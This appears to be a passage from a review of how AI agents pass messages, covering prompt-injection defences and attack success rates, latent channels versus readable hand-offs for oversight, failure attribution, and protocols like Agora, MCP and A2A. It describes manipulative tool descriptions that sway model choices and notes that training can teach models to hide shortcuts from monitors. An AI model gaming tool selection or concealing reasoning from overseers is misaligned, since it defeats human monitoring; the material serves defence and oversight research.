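One defense is to train the model to distinguish instructions from data, so that the agent can still read everything. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes StruQ as sending instructions and data through separate channels and training the model to follow only the instruction channel. Unlike a typed interface, StruQ leaves the data as free text, and its protection depends on how well the model learned the distinction.

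Models trained to resist such attacks have recently done well, but not perfectly. Attacks on one of them, Meta SecAlign, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on a harder benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026). *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The paper also cites a separate benchmark where attacks on six leading models succeeded 13% to 43% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the test.

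Even the lowest of these rates matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A typed interface that bans free text blocks it no matter how many times an attacker tries, although the attacker could also keep trying to produce a false value that helps the attack.

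Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against an automated attacker that revised its text according to what had worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall and let through at most 1.8% of attacks on any of five models, but on four of them it also reduced task completion the most. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 40.4%, while the number of successful attacks fell only from seven to two out of 389, because the model already resisted nearly all of them. That trade-off would probably not be worthwhile for a travel assistant that only searches for flights, but for an agent that can transfer money, preventing five more attacks might matter more than the lost tasks.

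Defences that keep free text but mark or filter it did worse on weaker models. *Spotlighting*, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini only from 52% to 47%. PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious text, stopped all the benchmark's fixed attacks on that model, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests made attacks more likely to succeed. With no defence, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified the task completely. The rate was 63.9% when the user named the action but left details such as the payee to a document, and 87.5% when the user left the action itself to the document. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the three rates ranked in the same order in a second set of tasks,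 which had 114 such cases.

Filters have particular trouble with the vaguest requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list, because an attacker can write the planted text as an ordinary entry on the list. Stricter designs also have difficulty with these requests. CaMeL's privileged model cannot write the program in advance if the agent has not yet read the list, and a typed interface can pass on only the actions that its developer included.

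## Evidence on whether readable messages help oversight

The security tests favour interfaces that let less text through, but there is also a safety argument for prose, which people and monitoring programs can read. If the travel-booking system reserves the wrong day, someone can open the log, find the message where the planner wrote "10 December", correct it and rerun the remaining steps. With a latent channel, the log would contain only numbers.

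### The case for readable hand-offs

In *Role Architectures* (2023), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes dividing important tasks among AI components with narrow roles, such as proposing, evaluating and carrying out plans, while people make the choices. No component has to be fully reliable, because the system acts in small steps that people can review and reverse. Reviewers must be able to follow what happens, so Drexler wants interpretability research to emphasise what a system "reads, writes, or communicates". Natural language is "one option" for making this communication understandable, and a more ambitious one is for components to exchange neural representations that people can explain.

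The forum essay *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* gives two reasons to study the links between parts of a system. First, they take less effort to study, because the parts can work together only if they keep to a consistent format, and anyone who learns that format can read every message in it. Second, they are easier to edit, because a link exists to carry messages, so changing a message should have fewer side effects than changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

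The essay is about parts inside a single neural network, and researchers would first have to decode the formats those parts use. One commenter doubts that such parts have clear boundaries, citing a function in the MySQL database that runs to more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. Components that exchange English avoid both difficulties, because a designer set their boundaries and people can already read English.

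*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues at several AI companies and institutes, makes a related case for monitoring the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On hard tasks a model needs this text as working memory, so a monitor that reads it can sometimes catch a plan to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because new training methods, or a move to reasoning in numbers instead of words, could end it. They ask developers to take that risk into account.

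Hand-offs between models give monitors a similar opportunity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability by bystanders as one benefit of a shared language. A forum post, *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, raises the concern that latent channels remove the step where agents had to put their thoughts into text.

### How a latent channel skips the words

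Researchers who work on latent channels see the same words as a bottleneck. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) calls natural language "lossy, ambiguous, and indirect". To send a message in text, the planner repeats three steps for every token:

1. It computes a long array of numbers, called a *hidden state*, from everything in its input.
2. It turns the array into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and picks one token.
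3. It adds that token to its input and starts again.

The worker then converts the message into its own arrays. The planner's arrays may have encoded how close it came to writing "16 December" instead of "9 December", but the worker receives only the date the planner wrote.

A latent channel passes the arrays themselves. Some methods send hidden states, and others send the *KV cache* (key-value cache), the numbers that a model stores while reading and uses each time it produces a token. A receiver with the sender's cache can continue almost as if it had read the sender's input itself.

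In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed the text and cache routes with two small Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. The text route took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing an 80-token analysis. The cache route took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to convert one model's cache into a form the other could use.

They also suggest that caches avoid some ambiguity, though they support this with an illustration rather than a measured result. In it, a coding agent tells a writing agent where to insert some text but doesn't make clear that a certain marker separates paragraphs, so the writer puts the text in the wrong place. The coder's cache would include the coder's understanding of the marker.

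### What latent channels gain

Four papers compare the accuracy of models that communicate through internal states with that of models that communicate in text. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li combine a hidden state from the sender with one in the receiver. Fu and colleagues train a small network to merge the two models' caches. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), Du, Wang and colleagues train the receiver to read a series of hidden states. In LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), all the agents reason in hidden states and pass on their caches, and only the last one writes words.

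| | Accuracy compared with text | Speed and cost compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li | Up to 27% better | Less than a quarter of the computation |
| Fu and colleagues | About 3.1% to 5.4% better | 2.5 times faster on average |
| Zou and colleagues | 2.8% and 4.6% better on average, in two team designs | 4 and 4.3 times faster, with 70.8% and 83.7% fewer tokens |
| Du and colleagues | 3.3 points better on simulated household tasks, 1.5 points worse on mathematics | Up to 24 times faster with compressed messages |

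The gain of up to 14.6% in the abstract of the LatentMAS paper is the average improvement over a single model. Compared with a chain of agents that write to each other, LatentMAS scored between 1.6 points worse and 5.4 points better, depending on the benchmark and the model. On a competition with 30 problems, a gain of 3.4 points amounts to one more problem solved.

Most of the saving in LatentMAS comes from agents no longer writing out their reasoning. On the hardest mathematics problems, fewer than 50 latent steps replaced more than 20,000 tokens of text. A monitor would therefore be unable to read either the agents' chains of thought or their messages. Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" that turns the hidden states into readable text, so oversight would depend on the accuracy of that translation.

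Later papers focus mainly on speed. In *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026), the receiver produced its first token up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. Accuracy rose by up to 8.6 points, but the comparison is again with a single model. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports a preliminary speedup of 8.5 times over text when the two models have different inputs, and *LatComm* (2026) reports answering questions about long articles three times faster.

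These speeds depend on where the models run. *Beyond tokens* gives the condition for a latent channel to save time:

time saved > set-up time + (message size ÷ bandwidth) + conversion time + insertion time

Sending a 100-megabyte cache over a one-gigabit-per-second network would take 0.8 seconds, more than half of the 1.3 seconds that the sender in the *Cache-to-Cache* example spent writing. On a single chip, the transfer would take almost no time.

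### Access to both models

A developer needs access to the internals of both models to use a latent channel. *LatComm* states that its method does not work with models available only through a text interface. Most outside developers who use the leading commercial models therefore cannot use it, although the companies that own those models could.

The receiver also has to be able to use the numbers it is sent. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, gave one copy of a small Qwen model a passage and another copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of questions without help and 66.5% when it could read the full passage. After the researchers trained a small adapter, it matched the higher figure when it kept its own cache and could also consult the sender's. When the sender came from a different model family, every method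 they tried did about as well as no help. Du and colleagues got a Llama model to use messages from a Qwen model, but they had to train the receiver first. As Deng and colleagues point out, text is the only representation that every model accepts.

Their experiments also show that an overseer could not fix a cache by making it roughly right. They replaced stored numbers in the receiver's cache with the closest ones that the same model had produced on other passages. The replacements were very similar to the originals, yet the model no longer answered any question correctly. Text is much easier to edit. The false name that Zeng planted halfway along a relay usually survived to the end, and an overseer could insert a correction in the same way.

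### Whether the receiver uses the message

A latent message can raise the receiver's accuracy without carrying information about the problem. Zhang and Emu (2026) tested this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by replacing the sender's message in LatentMAS with one it had produced for a different problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, latent messages raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by 15.0 points over no message. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points depended on the content. For a model twice the size, messages about the wrong problem produced 8.1 of the 10.0 points gained.

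The samples were small, with 60 problems for one model and 40 for the other, and there was no comparison with text. A written message about the wrong problem might also help, perhaps by prompting the receiver to work more carefully. Du and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the household tasks. The receiver succeeded 70.5% of the time with the right message, 61.4% with a message from another task, and 62.1% with no message. They had trained the receiver to respond differently to matching and mismatched messages, which may explain why the content mattered more.

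In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of separate features, and found that 88% of the features were lost when the state was converted to text and back. On tasks about concepts in several languages, the latent channel matched text but never did better. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or entirely encoded the form of the wording. This is evidence against the idea that the unavoidable loss described by Zhou and colleagues hurts performance in practice, although harder tasks might need some of the lost features.

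Wenzel's results also show that some information can be read from latent messages. A simple classifier identified the concept in a message 99.4% of the time from a compressed set of features, and 80.4% of the time from text. A program could therefore do some monitoring from numbers instead of text. But a classifier detects only what it was trained to detect, while a person reading prose may notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

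A developer who keeps text as the interface between components seems to give up more speed than accuracy. The experiments mostly used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so this trade-off might differ for the largest models.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Readable logs help overseers more if they make errors easy to trace. In research on *failure attribution*, people or models read the log of a failed run and identify the component and step that caused the failure.

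Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling these errors in the logs, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models given the same task identified the responsible component at most 53.5% of the time and the step where the error occurred at most 14.2% of the time.

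Those logs recorded what each component wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that the missing inputs made at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records. An agent that could search these records found the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When the researchers hid the inputs, the figures fell to 56% and 19%. Letting the agent rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy on steps to 33%.

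An overseer therefore needs to see the whole hand-off. If the log contains only the worker's message "Booked for 10 December", the overseer can't tell whether the worker misread the date or the planner sent the wrong one.

Newer models do better. In *CatchBench* (2026), which follows the procedure of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45.2% of failed runs, and repeated tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The best method that used only the structure of a run, such as the order of its steps, scored 21.1%. The gap roughly indicates how much readable content helps, but the methods also differ in other ways, and the models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step.

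Some of these scores may overstate how well models trace errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on one benchmark a classifier tied with GPT-4.1 even though it was given only one turn at a time and so could not compare steps. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the position of the labelled step in the log is the main confounder, so a method can score well by guessing where errors usually occur.

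Which step is to blame can also depend on how the decisive error is defined. Suppose the planner doesn't mention the traveller's wheelchair, the worker books an unsuitable seat, and the checker, which has the original request, approves the booking. The planner made the decisive error under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because its job was to catch such mistakes and the booking could still have been changed. Their annotators had complete and readable logs, but agreed only moderately well on which step was to blame before they discussed it, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

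### People reading logs

People have trouble with these logs simply because they are long. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. The researchers also tried an interface designed to help people find errors. It raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy, according to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). This is worrying for oversight because a confident reviewer may stop looking for errors.

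The same summary cites interviews with 17 developers who described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. The agents on the July 2026 message board wrote readable text, but METR still needed AI agents to go through the transcripts.

A better layout can help people understand what an agent did. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared the plain log of a coding agent with VibeTrace, a visual display of the same kind of run. Participants answered ten questions about what the agent had done, where it went wrong and why. With VibeTrace, they got 95% right and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the plain log. The study varied how people saw the record rather than how components wrote to each other, so a system could keep prose hand-offs and still get this benefit.

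### Whether a message reveals what drove the behaviour

A monitor also needs messages that reflect the real causes of what a system does. A model's answer may depend on internal computation that its chain of thought does not mention. Hand-offs in a strict relay are better evidence in one respect, because the message is the receiver's only source of information about the case. A monitor that reads the message therefore has all the case information that the receiver got. This does not hold if the receiver has a second source, such as a shared folder.

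The message still doesn't establish why the sender wrote it. If the planner tells the worker to book a particular airline because it is the most punctual, the monitor knows which airline the worker was told to book, but punctuality may have had nothing to do with the choice. The worker may also not do what the message asks. In the logs that Cemri and colleagues studied, agents often did not follow even their own reasoning.

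Training that penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up. This is also a reason for caution about relying on readable messages for oversight, though the evidence comes from reasoning text, not from messages passed between components.

Other causes are never logged. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that many of the runs it analysed came from commercial models whose makers hide the models' reasoning. The decisive mistake may have happened in that hidden reasoning and become visible only several steps later. An overseer who read the messages between components would see where the error first appeared in them, which may not be where it began.

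### Auditing typed messages

Typed messages are easier for software to audit, since a short program can check the date in every hand-off against the final booking. If the messages are paragraphs, a person or another model has to interpret each one. Reviewers also have less to read when messages are typed. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, a reviewer would check two median scores instead of a page of reviews.

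Bare values such as dates and scores are harder to audit than sentences when an auditor wants to know why a component chose them. A date alone doesn't show why the planner chose it or how uncertain the choice was. A sentence could give both, though the stated reason might be wrong. If a malicious review lowered one of the shopping agent's scores, an auditor couldn't tell from the number and would have to go back to the review text.

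Chen and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of natural language makes logs harder to interpret, but they did not test this. Their logs were JSON files containing prose messages. None of these studies gave reviewers the same failures recorded both in prose and as typed values, or compared either format with a latent channel that had a translation tool. In such a test, the prose and typed records would have to contain the same information.

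## Designs that restrict or check messages

A developer can use more than one message format. Agora switches between prose and agreed formats. Other designs put prose inside a typed wrapper, control the order of messages, or require each hand-off to include certain parts.

### Agora: prose first, then a routine

In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) introduced Agora to address what they call the Agent Communication Trilemma. They argue that no single format can be *versatile* (able to carry many kinds of message), *efficient* (needing little computing and network traffic) and *portable* (taking little programming to adopt) at once. A standard for bank data is easy to adopt because it covers a few well-known concepts, but it cannot carry a restaurant order. Prose can carry both and needs no special code, but every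 message then requires a model call, and ambiguity can cause errors, such as a reply in Celsius to a question about Fahrenheit.

In the first demonstration, one agent manages bookings for guided tours of London and another supplies weather forecasts. They begin in English, but once the cost of the model calls mounts up, they negotiate a *protocol document*, a plain-text description of the format for later messages. Each request then contains a location and a date, and each reply gives the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Each agent writes a short program, called a routine, for its own side, so later requests don't need a model to translate them. If a routine fails, the agents return to English.

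Each message in the new format includes the protocol document's *hash*, a short code computed from its text. A receiver that lacks the document can download it and check that the hash matches. This ensures that both agents use the same text, without the need for a central registry, but they may still interpret it differently. If a document left open whether the precipitation figure covered an hour or a day, the two models could write routines with different assumptions, and the error would recur in every later message. Because a model reads the document and turns it into code, a document from another party could also contain a prompt injection, which the hash would not reveal.

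Negotiating the weather protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average, so the routines pay for themselves by the third use. In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 service agents for things like hotel rooms, taxis and meals. The total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone. The set-up allowed routines to be reused often, because some assistants sent far more requests than others and agents could share protocol documents. These figures measure only cost, not whether fixed fields also reduced misunderstandings.

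*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes Agora as still a prototype. Of the nine open-source protocols it classifies, only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol let agents negotiate a new schema while they run. Sander and colleagues argue that negotiation severely reduces efficiency. Agora's figures suggest that this is true of one-off exchanges but not of recurring requests.

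### Typed envelopes around prose

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, has spread much further. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google now support it (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Before MCP, developers had to write separate code to connect each model to each service, which Sarkar and Sarkar describe as a long-standing bottleneck.

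The program that runs the model first asks an MCP server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a prose description and a JSON schema for its inputs. The model picks a tool and fills in the schema, and the server runs the tool. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes the inputs as typed and the results as structured. But *DADL* (2026) points out that MCP standardises only the interaction, not the content of the tool catalogue. For example, an airline could offer a tool whose schema rejects "next Wednesday" as a date, but describe the tool only as "manages travel".

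Google's A2A connects agents to other agents. Each agent has an *Agent Card*, a JSON description of itself, which it can publish on its own website, share privately or list in a registry. Other agents then send it tasks, follow its progress and receive files or data in return. Sander and colleagues class MCP's content as structured and A2A's as hybrid, meaning a message can contain text, structured data or both. All seven agent-to-agent protocols in their sample are hybrid. A2A therefore gives developers a standard way to organise tasks but leaves the wording of requests to the models.

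They also found that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement were largely missing from all nine protocols. A developer who wants to stop a travel agent from forwarding a passport number would have to add that rule separately. Sander and colleagues chose the protocols in July 2025, so the taxonomy, which dates from June 2026, may not cover later additions.

### How the wording of a description changes the choice

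A model cannot see the code behind a tool, so it chooses tools mainly by their descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording matters. For requests that a single tool could answer, they offered the model two copies of that tool with different descriptions. They ran every pair in both orders because models favoured whichever copy came first. Even with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

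One edit to the tool's description added that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When the description also included a usage example and claims that OpenAI and 100,000 users trusted the tool, the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to those of the original rose to about 12 to 1. Reasoning before answering did not protect OpenAI's o4-mini, which made no correct calls to the original when the other copy had the "most effective" claim.

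GPT-4.1 completed about as many requests correctly as before, because both copies did the same thing. In a real catalogue, the tool with the most assertive description might be worse than the alternatives, or malicious. An assertive description puts an instruction in a field meant for information, so it works like a mild prompt injection. Most of the ten models in the study had fewer than ten billion parameters, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be less susceptible.

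Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for careless tool descriptions rather than manipulative ones. They assessed 10,831 MCP servers and found repeated tool names, such as `read_file`, in about 73% of them. They also found 3,449 cases where a description misstated what an input means and 3,093 where it left out what the tool returns. These ambiguities, errors and omissions occur even though each tool has a schema for its inputs. According to *DADL*, most MCP servers are mechanical translations of existing technical documentation, which is one likely reason for these faults.

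Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether better descriptions matter, using ten groups of five real servers. The servers in each group did the same job. In each group they rewrote one server's description to be accurate, complete, concise and clear about when to use the server. GPT-4o-mini chose the server with the rewritten description for 72% of 1,000 requests. Random choice would give 20%, but that server may already have been chosen more often than that before the rewrite. The share was 78% for brief requests, such as "Read file", and 68% for the most detailed ones, so the description mattered more when the request was vague.

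In a separate test that varied one quality at a time, clearly explaining what the tool does and when to use it raised the tool's selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate by 8.8 percentage points and concision by only 1.5.

Models are therefore drawn to tools with empty boasts in their descriptions as well as those with clear and truthful ones, so a model's preference for a tool is weak evidence that the tool is good. Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of how each tool has performed for other agents, provided by a trusted third party or agreed on by many parties.

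### Local programs from one global plan

Components that exchange clear messages can still fail if the messages arrive in the wrong order, or if two components each wait for the other to send first (a *deadlock*). In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prevent these failures by having the developer write one program for the whole system. Their programming language is based on *message sequence charts*, standard diagrams that show each component as a vertical line and each message as an arrow.

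Software then derives a local program for each component, a step called *projection*. Three lines from the travel-booking system would give:

| Global program | Planner's program | Worker's program | Checker's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sends date to worker | Send date | Receive date | Nothing |
| Worker reserves a flight | Nothing | Reserve a flight | Nothing |
| Worker sends booking to checker | Nothing | Send booking | Receive booking |

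Each send and its matching receive come from the same line, so the developer cannot write one and forget the other. Before the system runs, software also checks that the sender supplies the number and types of values the receiver expects.

Projection handles branches by adding a control message. In one example, a planner decides whether a human should review a plan and sends the plan to an executor in either case. An orchestrator collects the result and any critique. The executor may finish before the reviewer, so an orchestrator that took the first message to arrive could get stuck. In the control message, the planner tells the other components which branch it chose, so the orchestrator knows to wait for the critique if there is a review.

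Bollig and colleagues prove that any partly completed run of the local programs can still finish properly, and they checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof covers workflows whose loops end. It does not guarantee that a model call will return, so a call that hangs could still hold up the system. Projection also preserves the order of steps, which is useful for oversight. If the global program requires the traveller's approval before payment, no local program can pay first.

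The proof does not establish that a model's output is true. In the main example, two LLMs read the same patient notes and separately judge whether a diagnosis, such as sepsis, applies. If they disagree, they exchange verdicts and reasons and reconsider, up to a fixed number of rounds. The user receives the verdict they agree on, or "unknown" if they never agree. If both models overlook the same laboratory result and conclude that a patient with sepsis does not have it, their verdicts have the correct type and agree at once, so the system returns the wrong verdict without a deadlock or a type error.

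A small experiment produced real cases of valid but wrong output. Bollig and colleagues asked models to write a global program that divided a calculation among three calculator components:

(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 ÷ (3 − x)

When x is 3, the last part divides by zero, and the whole answer was supposed to be 0. In all ten runs, GPT-4.1 wrote a program that passed every check on the first attempt, but only six of the programs gave the right answer. The other four set only the result of the division to 0 and returned −10, which has the correct type. A rule about division by zero is easy to read that way, so the mistake is a case of ambiguity or close to one. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts per run to pass the checks, but nine of its ten programs were right, so passing the checks easily did not indicate a correct answer.

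### Frameworks that give each hand-off set parts

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier attempt to replace conversation with documents. Its agents take roles modelled on those in a software company. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect uses this to produce lists of files, data structures and interfaces, a project manager assigns the work to engineers, and a tester checks the code. Each role has its own schema. Agents put their documents in a shared pool, read those relevant to their role, and begin work only when they have everything they depend on.

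Hong and colleagues wanted to prevent idle chatter between agents and the distortion of messages as agents relay them. They write that the documents their agents exchange contain all the necessary information. A schema cannot guarantee this, because it can require the product manager to list the user's needs but cannot ensure that the list is complete.

MetaGPT solved 85.9% and 87.7% of the problems on two programming benchmarks, more than the earlier systems in the comparison. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) credits it with substantially reducing hallucination and incoherence compared with unconstrained agents. But besides changing the message format, MetaGPT let its engineer agents consult the original requirements, run their code and correct it up to three times. Running the code added 5.4 points on one benchmark, so a higher score than a chat-based system's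 does not show how much the schemas contributed.

*Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically* (Wang, Moriyama and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of message format. It describes TalkHier, a Sony system that divides a supervisor's message into three free-text fields: instructions, background on the problem, and intermediate results. A separate team of agents evaluates each answer and sends back a summary of its criticisms. To measure what each part contributed, the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, a method called *ablation*. Every version used GPT-4o to answer multiple-choice questions on moral scenarios, college physics and machine learning.

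| Version of TalkHier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 87.21% |
| Plain text in place of the three fields | 84.43% |
| No intermediate results | 82.55% |
| No background | 78.30% |
| No background or intermediate results | 82.25% |
| No evaluation team | 76.15% |

Switching to plain text lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, while removing the background field lowered it by 8.9 and removing the evaluation team by 11.1. These averages give each subject equal weight, although moral scenarios supplied 895 of roughly 1,100 questions. Across all the questions, there were about 15 fewer correct answers with plain text and more than 80 fewer without the background. Plain text probably did less harm because agents could still mention the background in it, whereas agents without the field lost that information. This agrees with Bu and colleagues' finding that what a sender must include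 mattered more than whether it wrote prose or a list.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Removing the background alone did more harm than removing both the background and the intermediate results, which is hard to explain unless chance played a part. TalkHier is also expensive. It uses about 48,000 tokens and costs about $0.17 for each question on moral scenarios.

### One hand-off redesigned

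The planner's message to the worker in the travel-booking system can combine several of these ideas. On Monday 7 December 2026, the traveller has asked for an economy flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, around 7", mentioned a wheelchair, and added that the train would do if the fare is too high. The planner could send:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | `traveller = T4471, to = MEL, cabin = ECONOMY` |
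| Quantities | `date = 2026-12-09, depart_after = 18:00, depart_before = 20:00, passengers = 1` |
| Needs and doubts | `assistance = WHEELCHAIR, date_status = ASSUMED, time_status = ASSUMED` |
| Permissions | `may_hold = true, may_pay = false` |
| Reasons, in free text | "Next Wednesday" could also mean the 16th, and 7 could mean the morning. The train would do if the fare is too high. |
| Source | A link to the traveller's original message |

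Ordinary software rejects the message on receipt if a field is missing or has the wrong kind of value. The worker opens the traveller's original message and restates the booking it intends to make, and the software compares the restatement with the typed fields. Because the planner has marked the date and time as assumed, the worker holds a seat while the system asks the traveller to confirm them. The system changes `may_pay` to true only after the traveller replies. The booking tool enforces this permission itself, so a worker that overlooks the field still cannot pay.

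The `assistance` field also accepts NONE and UNKNOWN. Without UNKNOWN, a compulsory field would push the planner to guess when the traveller had not mentioned assistance. The planner's prompt includes an instruction to copy names, numbers and codes exactly, which helped preserve facts in Zeng's relays.

The free-text field needs its own rules. The worker may treat a reason as grounds to stop or ask a question, but not to override a typed value. If the planner has read web pages, the software should withhold the field from any component that can act, since a planted instruction could pass through it. The software should also withhold the source if it includes text from outside. The drawback is that the worker would then not see the remark about the train unless the schema had a field for alternatives.

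The design still depends on the planner to identify which details are uncertain. If the planner wrongly marks 9 December as confirmed, every automatic check passes. The worker might catch the mistake by reading the original message, but it could also make the same assumption.

Experiments support several of the parts separately, but none of them tested the whole combination:

| Part | Evidence so far | Not yet tested |
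|---|---|---|
| Typed identifiers and quantities | Typed values blocked every planted instruction in Jacob and colleagues' three applications | Whether they reduce wrong readings of a vague request |
| Markers for doubt | No direct test | Whether planners mark the right values as assumed or unknown |
| Permissions | Dividing tools between two agents stopped more than 99% of the attacks in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* | Permission fields that change after the user replies |
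| Free-text reasons | Removing the background field lowered accuracy by 8.9 points in the study by Wang, Moriyama and colleagues | Reasons placed beside typed values |
| Link to the source | Re-grounding recovered much of the lost accuracy in Bu and colleagues' mathematics chains | Bookings and other everyday tasks |
| Check on receipt | Clarifying questions raised average scores by about 3 to 5 points in Lin and colleagues' tests | Having the worker restate a booking before it acts |
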